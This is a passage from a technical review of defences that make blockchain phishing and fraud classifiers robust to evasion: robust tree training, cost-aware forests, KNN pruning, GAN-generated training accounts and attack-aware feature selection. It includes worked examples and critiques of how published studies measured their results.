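Retraining nearly stopped the attack on the loan model but barely helped the malware model. Each added feature records whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average. The attack must keep each new feature consistent with the two it depends on, which makes the search harder. But a ledger monitor would calculate such features from the payment, so they would always be consistent in a real payment. An attacker could avoid the obstacle by recalculating the features after each change during the search, and some of the benefit might disappear.

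The neural networks gave equally uneven results. Retraining cut MoEvA2's success from 100% to 0.8% on botnet traffic but only from 97.48% to 85.20% on loans. When Simonetto and colleagues retrained the loan network on examples from C-PGD, a weaker attack, MoEvA2 still succeeded 94.90% of the time. MoEvA2 needed about 12 generations to reach 84% success against the undefended loan network and 100 against the defended ones, so a tester who stopped early would have greatly overestimated the defence.

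### Building the attack into a tree

Solving the inner problem exactly for a forest is too slow to repeat throughout training. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced a general alternative that scores each possible split as if an attacker had already moved the nearby training points.

Ordinary tree training often scores splits by Gini impurity. For a group in which a share p is phishing, this is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by size, and the program picks the split with the lowest score. A robust program picks the split whose score is lowest after the attacker has raised it as much as possible.

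For the eight payments above, a threshold of 2.00 ether separates the classes perfectly and scores 0. But the offender can push the payments of 1.90 and 1.95 ether over it. The right side then holds four benign and two phishing payments, with an impurity of 0.44, and the left side holds two phishing payments, with an impurity of 0. The score, which is the weighted average of the two, rises to 0.33. At a threshold of 2.20 ether, the benign payment of 2.05 ether falls on the wrong side and the score is 0.20. No phishing payment can reach this threshold, so the score stays at 0.20 under attack.

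| Threshold (ether) | Score, unaltered | Score, worst case | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | 0.33 | 100% | 75% |
| 2.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Ordinary training sets the threshold at 2.00, and robust training sets it at 2.20. The robust tree catches every phishing payment with or without the attack, but it wrongly flags one of the four benign payments. One-off retraining had moved the threshold only to 2.03, because it accounted for one particular attack rather than everything the offender could do.

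Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, describe GROOT, a fast program of this kind. It can assume that only malicious examples move, as in the calculation above. Let L₀ and R₀ be the numbers of benign examples on the left and right, L₁ and R₁ the malicious examples that can't cross the threshold, and I₁ the malicious examples that can. The attacker does the most damage by placing x of the I₁ examples on the left, where:

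x = [L₀(R₁ + I₁) − L₁R₀] / (L₀ + R₀)

The program rounds x to a whole number between 0 and I₁. For the threshold of 2.00, L₀ = 0, L₁ = 2, I₁ = 2, R₀ = 4 and R₁ = 0. The formula gives −2, which the program rounds to 0, so the attacker leaves neither movable payment on the left, as in the example. This way, GROOT doesn't have to try every combination of moves.

GROOT also accepts a separate limit for each feature and direction. A defender could let the timestamp rise by up to a day but never fall, and let the gas limit change freely. The limits don't link features, so GROOT would also guard against impossible payments, such as one with a later timestamp and an unchanged block number. This is cautious, but it may reduce accuracy without adding protection against real attacks.

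Another method, TREANT, is more flexible than GROOT. Its users write rules for what an attacker can do, but it has to run a solver for every split it learns (*Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, 2021). Vos and Verwer compared the two methods on 14 datasets, with an attacker who could move every rescaled feature by 0.1. Accuracy under attack averaged 0.56 for ordinary trees and 0.77 for GROOT. TREANT did about as well as GROOT but took roughly 100 times longer. On two datasets, the ordinary tree was already as robust as GROOT's.

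### Costs, false alarms and forests

Chen and colleagues built unequal attack costs into robust splitting for both random forests and boosted trees. An expert rates the cost of increasing and of decreasing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. The lower the cost of a change, the wider the range allowed for it. For each possible split, the program assigns the training points that could cross it, one by one, to whichever side makes the split worse. This avoids testing all 2ⁿ assignments of n such points.

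Evading their robust forests took a change 3.52 times as large as evading ordinary forests, on average over four datasets. They measured each change by the largest change to any one feature, with equal costs for all features. The results on one dataset, ijcnn1, show how this average can mislead. The distance there rose from 0.028 to 0.111, but accuracy fell from 97.92% to 92.26%, close to the majority baseline of 90.50%. The published accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that recall for the rare class fell from about 0.92 to 0.19. The forest had become hard to fool mostly by giving nearly every input the same label. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this model is poor and see it as a reason to use realistic costs.

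Such costs were tested on Twitter spam, with 25 features and 19 versions of the cost ranges. The best version multiplied the cost of evasion by 10.6, but accuracy fell from 99.38% to 96.54% and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.89% to 4.09%. On a ledger with 1,000 benign payments for every phishing payment, those rates would mean about 41 false alarms per phishing payment instead of nine. An exchange might well reject the defence, or raise its alert threshold and lose some of the recall the defence was meant to protect.

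Training against a stronger attacker didn't always produce a stronger model. In the same group of cost settings, the version trained with the widest ranges had an evasion cost about a third of the best version's and raised more than twice as many false alarms. A defender therefore has to test several ranges rather than assume that the most pessimistic one is the safest.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) compared several robust tree ensembles on ordinary accuracy, accuracy under attack and training time. Forests built with GROOT and with the 2019 robust-splitting method clearly gave the best accuracy for their training time. They are therefore sensible candidates for transaction data, although the comparison doesn't show how they would handle linked features such as time and block number.

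### Pruning the examples that KNN stores

KNN is most fragile where examples of different classes lie close together, so Yang and colleagues remove training examples instead of adding them. Their method, adversarial pruning, deletes the fewest examples needed to keep any two with different labels at least 2r apart, where r is the size of the attack to withstand. For two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the smallest set to delete. For three or more, an exact solution is impractical on large datasets, but an approximate one still separates the classes.

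With r = 0.3, pruning increased the average distance to an adversarial example on all nine datasets, by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69 for k = 1 and 1.13 to 3.31 for k = 3. The same pruned data also made trees and forests more robust, by about as much as robust splitting did.

Pruning also has theoretical support. Yang and colleagues define the ideal classifier as the one that maximises the share of inputs that are classified correctly and have no adversarial example within distance r. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on pruned data approach this ideal as the amount of data grows.

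Pruning could fail badly on a ledger, though. If one phishing payment lies close to five benign ones, the method would delete the phishing payment, because that removes one example instead of five. When phishing is rare, it could delete most of the phishing examples and leave a KNN that is very stable because it labels almost everything benign. Yang and colleagues measured robustness only on inputs that the model classified correctly, so this measure alone wouldn't reveal the problem. A defender could limit the loss by using a smaller r or giving phishing examples more weight, but would have to check phishing recall either way.

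The choice of r also depends on the scale of the features. If time runs from 0 to 1 over a year, an r of 0.3 is about 110 days, far longer than most offenders would wait. Yes-or-no features create another difficulty because, under the largest-single-change distance, two examples that differ on such a feature are always exactly 1 apart, however similar they are otherwise. Yang and colleagues convert such data to other features first.

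### Training on generated accounts

Some researchers produce the extra training examples with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two neural networks together. The generator makes artificial rows, and the discriminator classifies rows as real or artificial. The generator improves until its rows are hard to distinguish from real ones. CTGAN is a GAN designed for tabular data.

In *Detecting Malicious Accounts showing Adversarial Behavior in Permissionless Blockchains*, Agarwal, Thapliyal and Shukla (2021) used CTGAN to generate 3,150 artificial malicious Ethereum accounts. Their dataset had 2,946 malicious and 680,314 benign accounts, with 59 features each. They also collected 1,736 malicious accounts from the following months, of which 1,249 were newly labelled and 487 older accounts that had stayed active. The table shows recall for malicious accounts.

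| Model | Real, held out | Real, later | Generated | Generated, after training on 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Decision tree | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| XGBoost | 0.70 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the neural network is robust and can detect any adversarial attack. Their results contradict this, because the network detected 95% of the generated accounts but only a quarter of the later real ones.

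The generated accounts aren't adversarial examples in the sense of the min-max objective, because CTGAN is trained to produce rows that resemble known malicious accounts and doesn't search for rows that the detector labels benign. An attacker who solved the inner problem could always leave an account unchanged, so such an attack can't raise recall on the accounts it starts from. Here the neural network did better on the generated accounts than on the real ones, which is a clear sign that the generated accounts weren't worst cases.

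A generated row may also describe an account that couldn't exist, or one that wouldn't be malicious. CTGAN learns typical combinations of values but doesn't enforce the rules that link counts, balances and dates.

Retraining on 1% of the generated accounts, about 32 rows, raised the forest's recall on generated accounts from 0.54 to 0.94. If so few examples are enough, the generated accounts are probably very similar to each other, and the forest may have learned to recognise CTGAN's output. Agarwal and colleagues don't report how the retrained models performed on the later real accounts, a more useful test. Generated samples can still help when a type of crime has few labelled examples, but that benefit is different from robustness to an attacker who searches for a weakness.

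### What a convincing test would include

A tester should split the transactions by time, and by sender where the data allow it, before copying or altering any of them. All versions of a payment then have to stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the retrained model can recognise altered payments in the test set because it memorised other versions of them during training.

The attack should change only illicit transactions and recalculate every feature that depends on the change, such as the block number after a delay.

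The tester also has to search for new adversarial examples against the finished, retrained model. Chen and colleagues built an adaptive attack of this kind for their spam detector. The attacker minimises:

Σⱼ wⱼ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|

Here wⱼ is the cost of changing feature j by one unit, with different values for increases and decreases. The weights come from the same cost ranges as the defence, so the attacker knows which changes the defence assigns a low cost. For forests on ledger data, a tester could run the exact solver on a small sample and a constrained search such as MoEvA2 on the rest.

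Testers should plot recall against the attack budget, using delays of an hour, a day, a week and longer, including some well beyond those used in training. If a larger budget makes the attack less successful, the search for attacks is failing and the tester needs a better search method.

An adversarially trained classifier should be tested on at least one kind of change that was left out of its training, because training against one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph in which training a tree ensemble against changes to a few features left it weaker against small changes spread over many. A model retrained on delays, for example, should also be tested on new addresses and split payments.

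Two comparisons would show how much of any gain comes from the defence. The first is with a model trained on the same number of additional, unattacked examples, to rule out the effect of more data or a different class balance. The second is with the original model, with its alert threshold lowered until it raises as many false alarms as the defended one. If lowering the threshold achieves the same recall under attack, adversarial training has no added benefit.

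Finally, the tester should repeat the training with different random seeds and splits. The Al-Emari test set has only 629 phishing transactions, so KNN's recall of 0.82 has a sampling margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Variation between training runs would add to that, and Alghuried and colleagues report only one result for each retrained model.

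## Feature selection as a defence

Feature selection removes some of a classifier's features, whereas adversarial training keeps them all and adds altered examples to the training data. If a sender can raise the gas limit for free, removing the gas limit from the detector's features makes that change useless for evasion. Alghuried and colleagues recommend both defences for Ethereum, but the usual feature selection methods don't account for attackers.

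### How ordinary selection works

Correlation analysis measures how closely each feature tracks the label and the other features. On Eth-PSD, Alghuried and Mohaisen found that the input data had the strongest correlation with the phishing label, followed by the block number and timestamp, the sender (0.36) and the receiver (−0.27). The transaction value had almost no correlation with it. A designer keeps the features that correlate strongly with the label, whether positively or negatively, and can drop one of any two that are nearly interchangeable, such as the block number and timestamp.

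Sequential forward selection starts with the single feature that gives the best model, then adds others one at a time until no addition helps. Recursive feature elimination trains a model on all the features, drops the least important one and retrains, until the desired number is left. Voting, which Kabla and colleagues used for Eth-PSD, combines three feature rankings and keeps the features that rank highly in at least two of them.

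All of these methods rank features by how well they predict the labels of unaltered data. A feature that an offender can change with no effort therefore ranks as high as one that takes a month to change, if both predict equally well.

Many detectors use learned representations, such as those inside a neural network, instead of selecting features from a list. Alghuried and Mohaisen count 18 detection schemes, nine of which use learned representations, but some studies appear in that count more than once. Counting each study once gives six with learned representations, three with traditional selection, one hybrid and two with no selection. Learned representations are harder to defend by selection because a designer can't easily tell which raw fields matter to the model.

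### Small feature sets on Eth-PSD

When Alghuried and Mohaisen ran forward selection on Eth-PSD, performance levelled off after three features and stayed level up to seven. They conclude that three features are optimal, but don't say which three. The input data, block number and timestamp have the highest correlations, but that combination isn't among the 13 sets they then tested.

The plateau may also come from a model other than the decision tree or KNN, so three may not be the best number of features for either. The chart shows performance as negative mean squared error, on a scale from −0.18 to −0.12. With yes-or-no predictions, an error of 0.12 would mean 88% accuracy, but the decision tree reached 97%.

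The table gives results on unaltered data for five of the 13 sets.

| Features | Tree AUC | Tree recall | KNN AUC | KNN recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, block number, timestamp, input data | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Sender, block number, timestamp | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Sender, timestamp | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Timestamp, value | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Sender, input data | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

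The last feature set is the only one of the 13 without a timestamp or block number, and it has the lowest recall for both models. Small sets seem to work on Eth-PSD mainly because they include time, whose predictive power may be an artefact of how the data were collected.

Dropping the value looks more promising. The tree's F1 is 0.96 with the sender, block number and timestamp, and adding the value doesn't change it. In the tests by Alghuried and colleagues, the uniform value change removed nearly all of the tree's recall. A tree without the value would be immune to that change, with no apparent loss of F1. KNN would benefit little, because the value change barely affected it, and its F1 would fall from 0.96 to 0.93. A correlation filter would also have dropped the value, but only because the value's correlation with the label is close to zero.

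Dropping the timestamp but keeping the block number would protect very little, because delaying a transaction changes both. A defender has to keep or remove such linked features together.

### What a small loss of AUC can hide

Alghuried and Mohaisen also used recursive elimination and correlation to choose smaller feature sets for CTD, the graph of Ethereum accounts. They trained LightGBM on 40,000 accounts, 135 of them phishing. The last column of the table is calculated from the recall.

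| Features | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Phishing accounts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.14 | about 12 |
| Five | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.04 | about 4 |
| Total transactions, incoming amount | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 1 |
| Total amount, inverse number of transactions | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 | about 3 |
| Incoming amount, outgoing amount | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 1 |

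Going from eight features to five lowers AUC by only 0.02, but the model detects about four phishing accounts instead of 12. With two features, it detects between one and three. Alghuried and Mohaisen conclude that a simpler feature set does no serious harm to accuracy, but these losses make that hard to accept for detection.

AUC can hide this because it depends on the ranking of all 40,000 accounts, while detection depends on the few at the top. The full model flags about 45 accounts, and 12 of them are phishing. Suppose those 12 each fall 2,000 places. The model no longer flags any of them, so recall drops to zero. But each still ranks above about 95% of benign accounts, so AUC falls by only about 0.004.

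Alghuried and Mohaisen treat a change in AUC as meaningful only if it exceeds 0.02. Under that rule, neither this hypothetical loss nor the actual loss of eight detections would count. On Eth-PSD, removing both time features lowers the tree's recall from 1.00 to 0.87, but its AUC falls by only 0.01, so that loss would not count either. A defender choosing features should instead compare recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

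### The advice to rely on time and addresses

Alghuried and colleagues describe the sender and receiver addresses as the features least affected by attacks. They also call time resistant and recommend combining it with the addresses. Their results on Eth-PSD give this some support. The random forest's recall was 0.86 after a one-day delay and 0.51 after a change of receiver, but only 0.02 after the uniform value change.

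Their results on the Al-Emari set support the opposite conclusion. Changing the addresses or the timestamp reduced phishing recall to zero for all three models, while changing the value left it between 0.27 and 0.39. Neither set of results is conclusive, because both depend on which other features each model had, and the Al-Emari models probably had only one group of features each.

In both cases, the drop in recall measures how much one model relied on a feature, not how hard the feature is to change. A feature that the model didn't use would look perfectly resistant, because changing it wouldn't reduce recall.

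Alghuried and colleagues argue that time and address patterns are hard to alter, but a sender chooses when to submit a payment, and new addresses are almost free to create. In a later paper, two of the same researchers, Alghuried and Mohaisen, class time as prone to manipulation and addresses as susceptible, so the two papers give conflicting advice about time.

Tests of one feature at a time also can't reveal a weakness of the recommended combination. If a model uses only time and addresses, sending a payment later and between new addresses changes every input. Alghuried and Mohaisen trained models on just the sender and timestamp, and the tree reached an F1 of 0.95 and KNN 0.94 on unaltered data, but they didn't test these models under attack.

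Alghuried and colleagues say in their abstract that they show the effectiveness of several defences, including enhanced feature selection. However, the only retraining they did was on altered examples. They didn't train a model on a selected set of features and then attack it, so their case for feature selection is an inference from experiments on other models.

### Selection that counts the attacker

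Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, a paper first published in 2016, add the attacker to the selection problem:

maximise G(θ) + λS(θ) over θ, subject to θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_d = m

Here θ has a 1 for each feature kept and a 0 for each feature dropped, d is the number of features available, and m is the number to keep. G is performance on unaltered data, such as accuracy. S is the average minimal evasion distance over the malicious examples, and λ is its weight. When λ = 0, the objective reduces to ordinary feature selection.

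Suppose a designer can keep only one of two features and measures S as the average cost of evasion in dollars. Zhang and colleagues divide each candidate's S by the largest S among the candidates, so the feature with the higher evasion cost gets a 1.

| Feature | Accuracy (G) | Average cost of evasion | S after division | G + 0.5S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas limit | 0.95 | $0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Age of the sending account | 0.92 | $20 | 1 | 1.42 |

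Ordinary selection would keep the gas limit because it is three percentage points more accurate. With λ = 0.5, selection would keep the age of the account instead, as it would with any λ above 0.03.

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues adapt forward selection and its reverse, backward elimination. At each step, their program trains a classifier on every candidate feature set, attacks that classifier and records G and S.

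They tested forward selection on spam with 500 possible word features and λ = 0.5. Without an attack, it did about as well as ordinary selection. Under attack, it caught significantly more spam at a 1% false-alarm rate when it selected 100 to 400 words. But an attacker who could change 20 words still had a good chance of evading the filter almost every time.

The second test used malicious PDF files and 114 keyword counts. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF, but removing them may break the file, so Zhang and colleagues allowed the counts only to increase. Their method again did better on average, but few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the classifier completely.

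In the PDF test, the method mostly chose features with higher values in malicious files than in legitimate ones. An attacker who can only raise such a value can't lower it to a normal level. Zhang and colleagues suggest selecting such features directly as a shortcut, since this requires no simulated attacks.

The shortcut could be misleading for blockchain transactions. Phishing payments in Eth-PSD tend to come later than benign ones, and a sender can only delay a payment, which would make it look more like phishing. The rule would therefore favour the timestamp as a feature, even if the pattern only reflects when the researchers' examples took place.

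Using the full method on ledger data would require some adapting. The attack that Zhang and colleagues use to calculate S needs a gradient, which decision trees don't have, but the exact methods for trees described earlier could replace it. The attack should also make only changes that the ledger's rules allow. *FraudBench* (2026), a robustness benchmark for financial fraud detection, makes the same point about tabular data in general.

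Computing time should be less of a problem. A dataset with eight features, like CTD, has only 255 non-empty feature subsets, so a defender could train and attack a model on each one instead of adding features step by step. Elliptic's 166 features have too many subsets to test this way, so a defender would still need a shortcut.

*On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes AREC, a later method that also picks features one at a time for both accuracy and robustness. It trains one classifier on the best feature, another on the best two, and so on, and a random selection of these classifiers makes each prediction. This makes the exact decision rule harder to predict, and it reduced evasion in tests on spam, malware and handwritten digits. But every classifier uses the first feature, so if that were the timestamp, delaying a transaction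 would affect all of them.

### Whether fewer features help

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that ordinary feature selection can make evasion easier, because an attacker may need to change fewer features. An invented detector with ten yes-or-no warning signs shows when this happens. Five of the signs cost an offender $1 each to remove, and the other five cost $10 each. The detector flags any payment with at least five signs. One phishing payment has eight, four of each kind.

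A smaller detector could use only the five signs that are easy to change, or only the five that are hard to change, and flag any payment that shows at least three of them.

| Detector | Signs the offender must remove | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| All ten signs | 4 | $4 |
| Five cheap signs | 2 | $2 |
| Five costly signs | 2 | $20 |

Both smaller detectors halve the number of changes needed for evasion. Keeping the features that are cheap to change also halves the cost of evasion, but keeping the costly ones makes it five times as high. Which features remain matters more here than how many. However, a detector that keeps only the costly features might detect less crime on unaltered data, which is why the formula includes G.

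Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, argue that using fewer features generally improves security. They trained logistic regressions with lasso, which penalises large weights and so pushes those of less useful features to zero. They object to comparing total changes between models with different numbers of features, so they divide the minimal distance an attack needs by the number of features for L1 and by its square root for L2.

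On images of the digits 7 and 9, cutting the number of features from 784 to 10 made the model about five times as secure by a combined score, but accuracy fell by about 4.5%. On PDF malware, a model with 10 features scored 70% higher, and its accuracy was 0.3% lower.

Much of this result comes from the choice of measure. In total L1 distance, the full digit model was three times as hard to evade as the small one. Bao and colleagues report that the small model is four times as hard to evade after the division, but their stated formula would give a factor of about 26.

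An offender pays the total cost of a change, not the average per feature. In the invented example, dividing the number of changes by the number of signs gives 0.4 for all three detectors, even though evading them costs $4, $2 and $20. Bao and colleagues defend the division by showing that altered examples stand out more statistically when there are fewer features. That would help a defender with a second monitor looking for unusual payments, but not the classifier itself.

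The case for removing weak features is stronger for attacks that make a small change to every feature at once, because the attacker has fewer changes to combine. The L∞ distance, the largest change to any one feature, needs no division, and it was ten times as large for the small digit model.

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) reports that feature selection made the networks more vulnerable, because each remaining feature had more influence on the result. The features were selected by mutual information, which measures how much a feature reveals about the label. However, some networks trained on the most important features resisted attacks better, so the paper leaves open whether more careful selection could help.

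Zhang and colleagues tested whether spreading weight evenly over many features makes linear classifiers harder to evade. Across 200 classifiers, they found almost no correlation between how even the weights were and how many changes evasion took. Checking the evenness of the weights is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model with attacks.

Meymani and Razavi-Far compared ordinary feature-reduction methods on a cybersecurity dataset with more than 260 features. To test changes at prediction time, they added the same number to every feature of every test row. Recursive feature elimination made decision trees more vulnerable, but mutual information made them less so, as did permutation importance, which ranks features by how much performance drops when their values are shuffled. No method consistently helped random forests.

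These results may be consistent with the malware study. When the same shift applies to every feature, a model with fewer features has fewer shifted inputs. But an attacker who can pick out the most influential feature benefits when the model concentrates its weight on a few features.

Meymani and Razavi-Far's main score is also easy to misread, because it measures only how much feature selection reduces the drop in performance under attack. For example, if an attack lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.60 without selection and from 0.55 to 0.50 with it, the drop shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05 and selection scores +0.25, even though it makes the model less accurate both with and without the attack.

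Bao and colleagues also suggest removing only features that indicate benign behaviour, since an offender wants illicit activity to look benign, not the reverse. On a ledger, a long record of ordinary payments could be a candidate for removal if it lowers an account's risk score, because the account's owner can add such payments by paying a fee for each one. Removing that feature might cause more honest accounts to trigger alerts.

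Removing a feature also lets the offender change it without affecting the score. That hardly matters for the gas limit, which has little to do with the crime. Removing the transaction value is riskier, because the detector would then give payments of one ether and a thousand ether the same score if their other features matched.
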